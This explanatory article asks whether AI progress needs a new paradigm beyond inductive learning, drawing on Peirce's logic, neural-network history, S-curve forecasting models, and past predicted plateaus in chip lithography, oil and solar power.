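# Will AI progress need a paradigm shift beyond inductive learning, and how can a plateau be told from the start of a new curve?

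## What is inductive learning, and what would count as a shift beyond it?

Inductive learning means drawing general patterns from particular cases, and nearly all of today's prominent artificial intelligence relies on it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns English from an enormous number of examples rather than from written rules. Its developers later grade its attempts at tasks. At both stages, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that its output fits the examples better or gets higher grades.

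The method has improved fast for more than a decade. Some researchers expect more computing power, more data and steady refinement to keep progress going. Others expect progress to level off until somebody finds a different basic method, which they tend to call a new paradigm. People use that phrase for anything from an extra step in training to a new idea of what learning is, so two forecasters can both predict a "paradigm shift" and expect very different changes.

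### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction. He got all three by rearranging the same three statements: a rule, a case that falls under the rule, and a result (*Charles Sanders Peirce*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In deduction, if a rule and a case are true, the result must also be true. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the rule is that whenever Anna eats at night, she leaves a dirty plate on the table in a shared kitchen. Anna ate last night (the case), so there is a dirty plate on the table this morning (the result).

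Induction means inferring a rule from cases and their results. For example, a housemate finds a plate on the table after each of twenty nights when Anna ate, and concludes that she always leaves one after eating. This conclusion rests only on observed frequency, so it doesn't guarantee that she will leave a plate on the twenty-first night.

In abduction, the housemate reasons from the plate found in the morning to what would explain it. The housemate saw nobody, but knows Anna's habit and infers that she ate last night. A burglar might have stopped to eat, which would also explain the plate, but that explanation is more contrived.

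Induction and abduction can be hard to tell apart. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may conclude that all elephants are grey simply from the count, which is induction. If they draw that conclusion because it best explains the count, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as abduction. Only the reasoning differs, since the data and the conclusion are the same in both cases. This makes the labels hard to apply to a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to see.

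"Abduction" also has two meanings. Modern philosophers mostly use it to mean judging which of several explanations is best. Peirce used it to mean coming up with explanations, and he thought it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). In his schema, a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. If he is right, the schema describes how to vet an idea but doesn't explain how anyone comes up with it.

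Invention is the part that matters most for science. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen eighth planet, and observers soon found Neptune. A longer table of Uranus's positions might have improved forecasts of its next position, but an unseen planet was a different kind of thing from anything in the table. The claim that induction cannot produce such guesses is one of the main arguments for a new paradigm in AI.

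### From written rules to learned ones

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) tells the history of AI as a contest between "hypothetical-deductive" machines, which apply rules people give them, and inductive machines, which get their rules from data.

The inductive approach to AI is older than the symbolic one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, developed from 1957, could learn such weights; its hardware version had 400 photoelectric cells and used electric motors to change the weights. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for a rival programme built on explicit symbols and logic. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer Perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or",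 which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Funders lost interest in neural networks, and the symbolic school dominated AI publications until the early 1990s.

It peaked commercially in the 1980s with expert systems. MYCIN, the model for many of them, diagnosed infectious blood diseases using 600 rules like "IF fever, THEN search for infection". These systems grew extremely complex but still performed poorly at tasks like speech and shape recognition, and the market for them collapsed.

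Neural networks returned with more layers, an efficient way of correcting the weights in all of them (backpropagation, popularised in 1986), and eventually far more data. Yann LeCun's early system for reading postal codes used 9,298 handwritten digits. ImageNet, a later collection of labelled photographs, grew to 14 million. At a 2012 contest on part of ImageNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group beat the specialists. A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered error rates of about 27 per cent for the best rivals and 17 per cent for the network. The researcher also remembered LeCun being asked whether the winning models differed fundamentally from those he had invented in the 1980s, and answering that they were "exactly the same".

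The inductive principle had been available for decades before it became dominant, but there had been too little data and computing power to make it work well. People still labelled the images, chose the number of layers and decided what counted as an error, but the machine now produced the rules that programmers used to write.

### How a current model is made

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model receives text and predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training process adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this over close to all the text on the internet produces a model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to be helpful.

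Many developers now add a middle stage of training on selected mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage usually uses 100 to 500 billion word fragments and is meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. It cites a comparison in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models, whose earlier training included a lot of worked reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, whose training lacked such material.

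Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, adjusting the model according to how well its attempts turn out. In the early version, as The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* explained in 2024, people compared pairs of answers, a separate network learned to predict their preferences, and developers adjusted the model's weights to favour answers with a high predicted score. In mathematics and programming, a checker can grade the answers because they are either right or wrong.

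In practice, the training stages are less neatly ordered. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous, went through a small round of fine-tuning on curated long reasoning, then large-scale reinforcement learning. Its developers then fine-tuned again on the reinforced model's best outputs and finished with more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as one pipeline run twice. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later model's recipe, which trains separate specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then replaces the old mixed reinforcement stage with distillation. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of others.

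The last ingredient is extra computation at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps applies more computation to the same question without changing the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* offers three levels of effort. Its developers prepared each level during reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty and amount of working space.

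### A narrow and a broad sense of "inductive"

In the narrow sense, inductive learning means fitting a model to human-made data. Critics who call language models glorified autocomplete have this sense in mind, and it describes pretraining well. In the broad sense, it means generalising from any observations, including the outcomes of the system's own trials. Reinforcement learning goes beyond the narrow sense but is still inductive in the broad sense, and for some forms of it this can be proved algebraically.

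Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, start from the quantity that pretraining and fine-tuning both minimise:

loss = − average of log π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a continuation found in the training data, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Minimising the loss makes the observed data more probable. The data can also come from the model itself. The model answers x several times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and only the right answers are used as y. Minimising the same loss on these answers is a reinforcement learning update. This procedure still fits a pattern to examples, but the examples are the model's own correct answers.

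Each correct attempt gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that are correct, and each wrong attempt gets a weight of zero. With four successes in sixteen attempts, each success has a weight of four. With no successes, the model learns nothing from that problem. Hard problems therefore contribute rarely. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, sixteen attempts will include at least one success only about 15 per cent of the time.

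This equivalence holds for what Song and colleagues call suitable objectives, and it is exact for a recent method named MaxRL. The classic method, REINFORCE, fits the same target but gives more weight to problems that the model already solves often. The popular methods PPO and GRPO add other components. The experiments used small models, with 124 million and 760 million parameters, but the algebra does not depend on model size.

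Training on human feedback is a borderline case, since the preferences it fits are human-made data. A control system for fusion reactors is a clearer case. Researchers at Princeton trained a network on experimental data to predict when the magnetic field holding the hot plasma would tear, then used reinforcement learning to find adjustments that prevent it. As The New Atlantis notes, nobody programmed physics equations into the controller. It had no human writing to imitate either, and it is plainly inductive in the broad sense.

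The strength of a sceptic's claim depends on whether they mean induction in the narrow or the broad sense. The objection that AI cannot get past what people have written applies to narrow induction, and training a system on its own trials already answers part of it. Saying that AI must get past inductive learning is a much stronger claim if "inductive" is meant broadly, because AI would then need to do something other than generalise from experience of any kind.

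### Three sizes of change

| Size of change | What is new | What can stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | The data or feedback at some point in training | The network's design and the way it learns | Reasoning models (2024) |
| Architecture | How the parts of the network connect and pass information | Learning by adjusting weights to fit examples | The transformer (2017) |
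| Principle of learning | Where the system's rules come from | Perhaps only the computers | The move from hand-written rules to learning |

Reasoning models count as a new stage because developers made them by adding reinforcement learning to pretrained transformers. The transformer was a larger change. It lets each position in a text draw directly on the other positions available to it, whereas earlier language networks passed information along word by word. Its training objective, predicting the next word, was already familiar. The move from rules to learning changed the source of a system's competence and left little of the older engineering in use.

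These sizes measure how much of the method changes, not the effect on performance, so a new stage can raise capabilities more than a new architecture does. Some events are also hard to classify. By LeCun's account, the networks of 2012 were old designs on a larger scale, so the field changed that year by building on a different principle, which itself dated from the 1950s.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the same history as a family tree, in which a future general AI would share a more or less recent ancestor with today's language models. Critics who sound alike disagree about how recent that ancestor would be. By the essay's account, LeCun thinks the field went wrong with language models and expects their successor to be another form of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects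 that deep learning will have to be combined with something else, which is closer to a change of principle.

### S-curves, ceilings and plateaus

Arguments about whether a method is running out usually assume that its progress follows an S-curve: nearly exponential growth at the start, then a slowdown, then a levelling off. The standard version is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

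The quantity y(t) is the level reached at time t, and exp is the exponential function. L is the ceiling, which the method approaches but never passes, however much effort goes in. The number k sets how steep the rise is. The time m is the inflection point, when growth is fastest in absolute terms and y is half of L.

With a ceiling of 100, k equal to 1 per year and m at year 5, the level is 0.7 at the start, 1.8 after one year and 4.7 after two, so at first it multiplies by about 2.7 a year and looks exponential. It reaches 50 in year 5, 88 in year 7 and 99 in year 10. Percentage growth slows from the beginning, though very slightly at first, while absolute growth speeds up until the midpoint.

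A plateau is a period in which a measured quantity hardly improves, whatever the cause. Observers who reported a slowdown in late 2024 were claiming a plateau, which a ceiling could cause, but so could a shortage of chips or the way progress is measured. On a test marked out of 100, scores must flatten near the top even if AI systems keep improving, which is known as benchmark saturation. Forecasters therefore rely on measures with no maximum score. One is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

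## How can several S-curves add up to one steady trend?

A measure with no maximum score can keep rising even if every method behind it has a ceiling, as long as new methods arrive in time. Airspeed records, for example, kept rising because jets took over as propeller aircraft neared their limits. Each method follows its own S-curve, and over a long enough period the successive curves can look like a single exponential.

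### Price, Foster and Kurzweil on successive curves

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described such chains in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, with the number of journals doubling roughly every fifteen years. Price pointed out that this couldn't last, because within another century there would be more scientists than people. He expected the growth to turn logistic. But he noticed that some quantities had levelled off and then begun to climb again, which he called escalation. The count of known chemical elements slowed in the nineteenth century as chemists used up what their methods could isolate. It rose again when physical techniques became available, and once more around 1950, when physicists were making elements heavier than uranium. Price treated escalation as one of several possible outcomes when growth meets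 a ceiling, along with wild fluctuation.

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, applied S-curves to companies in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Early spending on a new technology brings little improvement because researchers are still learning. Later spending brings a lot, until the technology nears its limit and improvement slows again. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis summarise the theory in *Demystifying Disruption* (2010) as a warning that established firms fail if they miss the switch to a technology that overtakes their own. Many managers concluded from the theory that a company should switch when the curve flattens.

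Foster put effort on the horizontal axis, whereas most later charts, including most charts of AI progress, use time. A curve plotted against time also flattens when people stop working on the technology, even if the technology is far from its limit.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the most ambitious claim in the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy during the twentieth century, using five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil called each kind of hardware a paradigm and argued that as one runs out, the pressure to find its successor grows. A new paradigm in his sense changes the components, but the same program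 can run on transistors or vacuum tubes, so the change is far smaller than a new principle of learning.

Kurzweil's "pressure" does not explain why the next curve should arrive on time. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer a more definite mechanism. In their model each technology grows logistically:

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/u)

Here y is the technology's level, r is its growth rate and u is its ceiling. The ceiling rises while related technologies are more developed than this one, and it never falls. Growth in one technology can therefore restart growth in related ones. The idea came from computer chips, whose clock speed and power use levelled off while the number of transistors per chip kept climbing because manufacturers added more processor cores.

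Roman and Bertolotti's main simulation links ten technologies, each to five others on average, and gives all ten the same growth rate. It shows that links between technologies are enough to renew growth, without a new paradigm of any size. Since they did not measure the links between real technologies, forecasters can't use the model to predict how long a particular plateau will last.

### Fitting a sum of logistic curves

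Perrin Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel set out the standard way of breaking a long record into S-curves in *A Primer on Logistic Growth and Substitution* (1999). They treat the record as a sum:

N(t) = Σ Lᵢ / (1 + exp(−4.39 · (t − mᵢ) / Dᵢ))

Lᵢ is the amount that curve i eventually adds, mᵢ is its midpoint, and Dᵢ is the time it takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of Lᵢ. The constant 4.39, the natural logarithm of 81, gives Dᵢ this meaning. The analyst chooses how many curves to use, and a computer finds the values that bring their sum closest to the data. To check one curve, the analyst subtracts the others from the data, calculates the fraction f that the remaining curve has completed, and plots the logarithm of f/(1 − f) against time. A logistic curve gives a straight line on this plot.

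Such curves fit many kinds of data. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) lists nuclear explosions, the population of Japan and the number of American universities among the series that Meyer modelled. But a good fit is weak evidence that the separate curves exist, because each curve adds three numbers that can be adjusted to match the data.

The Gompertz function is a single lopsided S-curve that grows fastest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling, earlier than a logistic curve does. In *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, Rządkowski (2024) reproduced it very accurately as a sum of three logistic curves, two rising and one falling. An analyst who didn't know where the data came from might have mistaken this single process for two new technologies and the decline of an old one.

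If new curves arrive at regular intervals and each adds the same amount, the long-run trend is a straight line. For the trend to be exponential, each curve has to add more than the previous one, by a constant factor.

### A worked example with tenfold gains

It is simpler to let each method multiply what came before, a form that a 2026 model of AI progress also uses. Suppose that each new method eventually raises capability tenfold:

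C(t) = (1 + 9s₁(t)) · (1 + 9s₂(t)) · (1 + 9s₃(t)) · …

Each s rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, so each bracket rises from 1 to 10. Let the midpoints fall in years 3, 6, 9 and so on, and let each curve take 2.2 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

Capability then grows tenfold every three years, so it doubles about every 11 months on average (36 months × log 2 / log 10 = 10.8). The doubling time lengthens to about 17 months between one method and the next, and shortens to about 8 months when a method is taking hold. These swings are larger when each method matures faster. If a curve takes only a year and a half to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the average trend is the same, but the doubling time varies between about 5 months and about three and a half years, and the record would look like a staircase.

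Now suppose that no fourth method arrives. The table compares the two cases, using the original 2.2-year curves.

| Year | Capability if the third method is the last | Capability if new methods keep coming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 56 | 56 |
| 8 | 204 | 205 |
| 9 | 549 | 561 |
| 10 | 892 | 1,037 |
| 11 | 984 | 2,045 |
| 12 | 998 | 5,610 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 56,000 |

In year 9 the third method is at its inflection point and the two records differ by 2 per cent, which is too small for most measurements of technology to detect. Over the next year capability grows by 63 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second. Even 85 per cent is slow for this series, because that year falls in the lull between two methods, so an observer would see a slowdown in either case. The difference becomes obvious only between years 10 and 11, when capability grows by 10 per cent in the first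 case and 97 per cent in the second.

The trend ends quickly because the gains multiply. By its midpoint, a method has already raised capability by a factor of 5.5, leaving a further factor of only 1.8. Its percentage growth is fastest earlier, when s is about a quarter. Someone who extends the trend by three years from the point when the third method's absolute growth is fastest will forecast more than 5,000, but the true figure will be just under 1,000 if no new method follows.

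Unlike real forecasters, the observer in this example also knows that methods arrive every three years and bring tenfold gains. Without that knowledge, a flat year 11 could equally mean that the fourth method is late. The first three curves are evidence about the fourth only if the same conditions produced all four.

### Disk-drive makers and their different limits

The example assumes that a method's ceiling is the same for everyone who uses it. In 1992 Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested this assumption on the disk-drive industry in a pair of papers titled *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*.

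Part I dealt with components, such as the head that reads and writes data on the disk. Manufacturers had long used ferrite heads, and a newer thin-film technology was expected to pack data more densely. Some companies concluded that ferrite was near its limit and switched to thin film. Others kept refining ferrite and reached densities well beyond those at which their rivals had abandoned it. The curve flattened at different heights for different firms, and those that switched early gained no strategic advantage.

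Christensen also suggested that expecting a plateau can cause one. A company that expects a technology to mature moves its engineers elsewhere, the technology then stops improving at that company, and the forecast seems to have been correct.

In the companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen examined architecture, meaning how components fit together. New companies had an advantage over established ones in architectural innovation, but not in new components. The important architectural changes in disk drives were moves to smaller formats. Small drives at first held less data than large ones, but they sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared about size. On a chart of capacity alone, such a drive would have looked like a step backwards. A successor technology's S-curve can therefore start on a different measure from the one forecasters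 are watching.

Christensen's evidence comes from only one industry, and thin-film heads did eventually replace ferrite heads. The evidence is about when a limit arrives and how reliably firms can see it, but it doesn't show that technologies have no limits.

### Long waits and sudden steps

Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve on a wider sample in 2005. They took 14 technologies from four markets (lighting, computer memory, display monitors and desktop printers). For each technology, they reconstructed the yearly performance of the best product on sale, using the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps and pixels per square inch for monitors. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, rather than tracing the single S that the standard theory predicts. The curves of rival technologies crossed several times or never, whereas the theory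 predicts that each new technology starts below the old one and crosses it once.

The pattern held when Sood and Tellis enlarged their sample to 36 technologies in seven markets. They report that gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front.

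These results depend on what counts as a technology. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, so carbide and tungsten filaments both belong to incandescent light. By that standard, all neural networks that learn from examples might count as one technology, and reasoning models would be a step within it. The results refute the idea that each principle produces a single S-curve, but progress within a principle could still be a chain of smaller S-curves, since a steep enough S-curve looks like a step. That version of the theory is hard to refute, so it predicts little.

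Some of the flatness may also come from the data, if they track products on sale rather than laboratory results. A laboratory can improve a lamp every month while the best lamp in the shops stays the same for years because of production constraints, regulation or agreements between competitors.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the staircase into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. One part of the model predicts the length of the next wait, and the other predicts the size of the next step. The expected wait is the product of a typical value for all technologies, the technology's own tendency, and the effect of circumstances such as the number of competing technologies. For a technology with no history, the model relies on data from the other technologies. As more of its waits are recorded, the forecast shifts towards the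 technology's own record. The part for step sizes works the same way.

The researchers had usable data for 25 technologies in six markets, a total of 804 technology-years. They hid the last five years of each series and used several models to predict them. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which an error of 0.20 is a miss of about 22 per cent. Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Adding information about circumstances to the models reduced Step And Wait's error to 0.13 but increased the logistic curve's to 0.31.

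The much cruder method of predicting no change also did well, with a median error of 0.24, lower than that of any smooth curve without extra information. When waits last for years, this prediction is usually right over a five-year period, but it misses every jump, and forecasters most want to know about the jumps. Step And Wait also missed some of them. Its predictions for light-emitting diodes were off by a factor of about four, and every other model's were off by a factor of three or more.

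Glavackij and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different measure, the number of research papers published in each technical field. S-curves mostly forecast no better than ARIMA, a routine statistical method that extrapolates from a series' own recent values, and for a few emerging technologies their errors were about a hundred times larger. Paper counts measure research activity and reflect performance only indirectly, but S-curve forecasts fail for the same reason with both measures, because there is too little data early in a technology's life to determine the curve's shape, and by the time there is enough, most of the growth is over.

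Assuming a steady exponential by default is no safer. Under Kryder's law, a popular rule named after Mark Kryder of the disk-drive maker Seagate, the density of data on magnetic disks was supposed to double about every 13 months. But magnetic storage took 28 months to double over the whole period that Sood and colleagues studied. People had based the rule on a period of unusually fast growth.

### What this does to the rule "switch when the curve flattens"

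Flat stretches are normal and their usual length varies greatly, so a flat curve may not be the sign of exhaustion that the rule assumes. The table gives average waits and steps estimated with the Step And Wait model by Sood and colleagues, with the steps converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Technology | Average wait between steps | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 12% |
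| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 years | 31% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years | 260% |
| Liquid crystal displays | 3.3 years | 65% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 years | 42% |

Five years without improvement would be normal for lamps but alarming for magnetic disks. A manager who abandoned any technology after five flat years would have given up on optical storage before a typical improvement, which more than tripled its density. A flat stretch is therefore informative only when compared with earlier gaps between improvements in the same technology, and a young technology has had few of them.

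A long wait does not reliably lead to a big step, either. Once the model allows for other influences, each additional year of waiting goes with a step only about 2 per cent larger. But across the 25 technologies, those with longer waits tended to take smaller steps. The number of technologies competing in the same market matters more. When there are more of them, waits are longer and steps smaller. The researchers had expected this pattern because competing technologies might divide a limited supply of money and researchers, but they had no data on research spending to check this explanation.

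If that explanation is right, it strengthens Christensen's point about self-fulfilling forecasts. When money moves from an old technology to a promising new one, the old one improves more slowly, whatever its limit. A forecaster who sees a flat curve should therefore ask how much effort is still going into the method before concluding that it has reached its limit.

Step And Wait cannot settle the matter either, because it sets no limit on improvement. After every wait it predicts another step, however far ahead the forecast runs. Its estimate of when a pause should end therefore assumes that the technology can still improve.

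The opposite mistake, staying too long with an old technology, is also expensive. Liquid crystal displays first beat cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Samsung had backed liquid crystal and became the world's largest maker of liquid crystal monitors. Tubes were still improving late in the contest, so a company waiting for their curve to flatten would have had no warning. The useful evidence was that liquid crystal displays were improving faster.

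## Which predicted plateaus outside AI were overcome, and which held?

Experts once expected growth to stop in chip-making, American oil production and solar power, but in all three it continued or resumed. The airspeed record and processor clock speeds stopped rising, although many people in those industries had expected further increases.

### Optical chip-making

In optical lithography, manufacturers make chips by shining light through a patterned template onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer patterns fit more transistors on each chip, so progress in computing has depended heavily on the smallest feature a machine can print. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that optical lithography was near its end. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning from trade journals, company records and interviews with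 more than a hundred people.

The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of lens size, and k depends on the quality of the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process. The experts thought that light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres would be impractical, that NA could not exceed about 0.167 and that k was about 1. These values gave a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

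The formula was correct, but the limit on NA came partly from how chip factories worked. A larger lens prints finer features but stays in focus over a smaller depth:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

When k is 1, the ratio of the depth of focus to the smallest feature size is 0.5/NA. Chip makers wanted a ratio of three, to leave a margin of error, so NA could be no more than 0.167. During the 1980s they learned to work with a ratio of about one, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon found ways to make much larger lenses, and better resists and process control reduced k. The table shows how each change affects the limit.

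| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | NA | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| With larger lenses | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| With the best k in research settings | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns, which implied that optical lithography would need replacing within three or four years. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns, though he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". He thought materials would be the obstacle this time, because almost everything absorbs the shorter wavelengths of light that finer features seemed to require.

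Materials did stop the move to light of 157 nanometres, which manufacturers abandoned partly because suitable lens crystals were so hard and expensive to grow, as Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* recounts. They went back to 193 nanometres and put liquid between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA above 1. By then k was close to its theoretical minimum of ¼. With k at that minimum and an NA of 1.35, the formula gives about 36 nanometres, a fortieth of the limit predicted in 1977. Manufacturers made even finer patterns by exposing the same layer more than once. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, began to take over the finest layers of the most advanced chips only around 2019.

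Engineers therefore kept improving the old method for about four decades. Even extreme ultraviolet machines still project the image of a mask onto a wafer, though they use mirrors instead of lenses.

The rival methods had looked better on the measure that forecasters were watching, which was how narrow a line they could draw. Researchers using electron beams drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later, according to the engineer Fabian Pease. But electron-beam and X-ray machines processed wafers more slowly than optical ones. X-ray masks were also fragile and had to be as small as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were meant to make features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 X-ray machines would have had to reach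 about 0.1 microns to displace optical ones.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue, reaching about 64,000 components in 1975, and the forecast was close.

In 1975 Moore attributed the past growth to larger chips, finer lines, and designers' growing skill at removing wasted space, which he called "cleverness". A new type of memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so cleverness could contribute little more. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years.

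Moore was right that growth would slow, but it slowed sooner than he predicted. He had expected another five years of annual doubling because Intel was developing larger versions of the new memory chip. Stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in these larger chips, so Intel never sold them, and growth slowed at once. Larger chips and finer circuit lines then sustained growth at the lower rate. The largest chips now hold more than a hundred billion transistors.

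Moore's forecast had a firmer basis than the lithography forecasts because wasted space on a chip cannot fall below zero, whereas the limits on lenses and resists reflected what engineers could do at the time. Moore also treated clever design as one of several sources of growth, so exhausting it would slow the trend rather than cause a plateau.

### American oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast a peak in American crude oil production. He reasoned that production of a finite resource must start and end at zero, and that the area under the curve of yearly production cannot exceed the total recoverable amount. The United States had already produced about 52.5 billion barrels. If the total was 150 billion, production had to peak in about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, as much as eight fields the size of the giant East Texas oil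 field, delayed the predicted peak only to about 1970.

Production did peak in 1970, at 9.64 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. It then fell for most of the next 38 years, with a partial recovery between 1976 and 1985, when Alaskan oil was arriving. It reached its low of 4.95 million barrels a day in 2008, according to the US Department of Energy.

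Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. U.S. production reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, passing the 1970 record, as the EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) reported. It reached 13.7 million in 2025, and the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

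Hubbert had counted only oil that the techniques of the 1950s could extract, about a third of what was underground. He expected better techniques to slow the decline after the peak, but not to produce a higher peak. Yet his paper described how new techniques had done so in Illinois. Prospectors working from surface geology had found most of the oil that method could find by about 1910, and production declined for the next 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, which reveal buried rock structures, and production soon reached a second, much higher peak.

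Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that this example should have ruled out any forecast based on a single curve. Hubbert assumed that the United States would follow Ohio, where production had peaked in about 1896 and then declined steadily. But Ohio passed that peak in 2019. By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, well above Hubbert's higher total.

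Deming's conclusion that a forecast of this kind had little or no predictive value is too harsh. Anyone who relied in 1956 on Hubbert's 1970 date for the peak would have been right about the direction of American oil production for most of the next half-century. Hubbert estimated the limit of known methods fairly well, but that estimate could not rule out a new method.

### Solar power

For years, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly additions of solar capacity levelling off or falling. This in effect placed the peak in yearly additions, and so the inflection point in total solar capacity, at about the time each report was published.

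The 2015 edition projected that yearly additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to an analysis by the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency (pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*). The 2018 edition projected a steady decline in yearly additions until 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency updated its starting point each year to match the latest installations but kept almost the same flat trend from there.

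These scenarios were based on government policies and were not pure forecasts, but the agency's more ambitious scenarios were also low. In its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, solar additions peaked at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040, according to researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine. The world installed 634 gigawatts in 2025. The LUT team reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency's poor record was specific to fast-growing renewables. Solar power beat the scenarios because manufacturers kept making familiar kinds of panel more cheaply and in larger numbers, which required no new principle.

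Solar additions are now falling for the first time in more than a decade. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, 14 per cent less than in 2025. The main cause is a rule change in China, which accounted for over 60 per cent of new capacity in 2025. Chinese solar producers now have to sell their power on the open market, at far lower prices than before. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 37 per cent less this year. In August it still forecast 649 gigawatts worldwide, and by November it had cut this to 556, so specialists with detailed market data did not forecast the fall until most of the year was over.

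Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. The IEA's forecast for 2030 is 632 gigawatts, almost exactly the 2025 level, so the agency is again predicting a plateau. It may be right this time, since some large markets already produce more solar power at midday than their grids can use. But solar supplied only a little over 8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), whose title gives an earlier IEA count of that year's additions. Better storage and stronger grids could therefore make room for much more solar.

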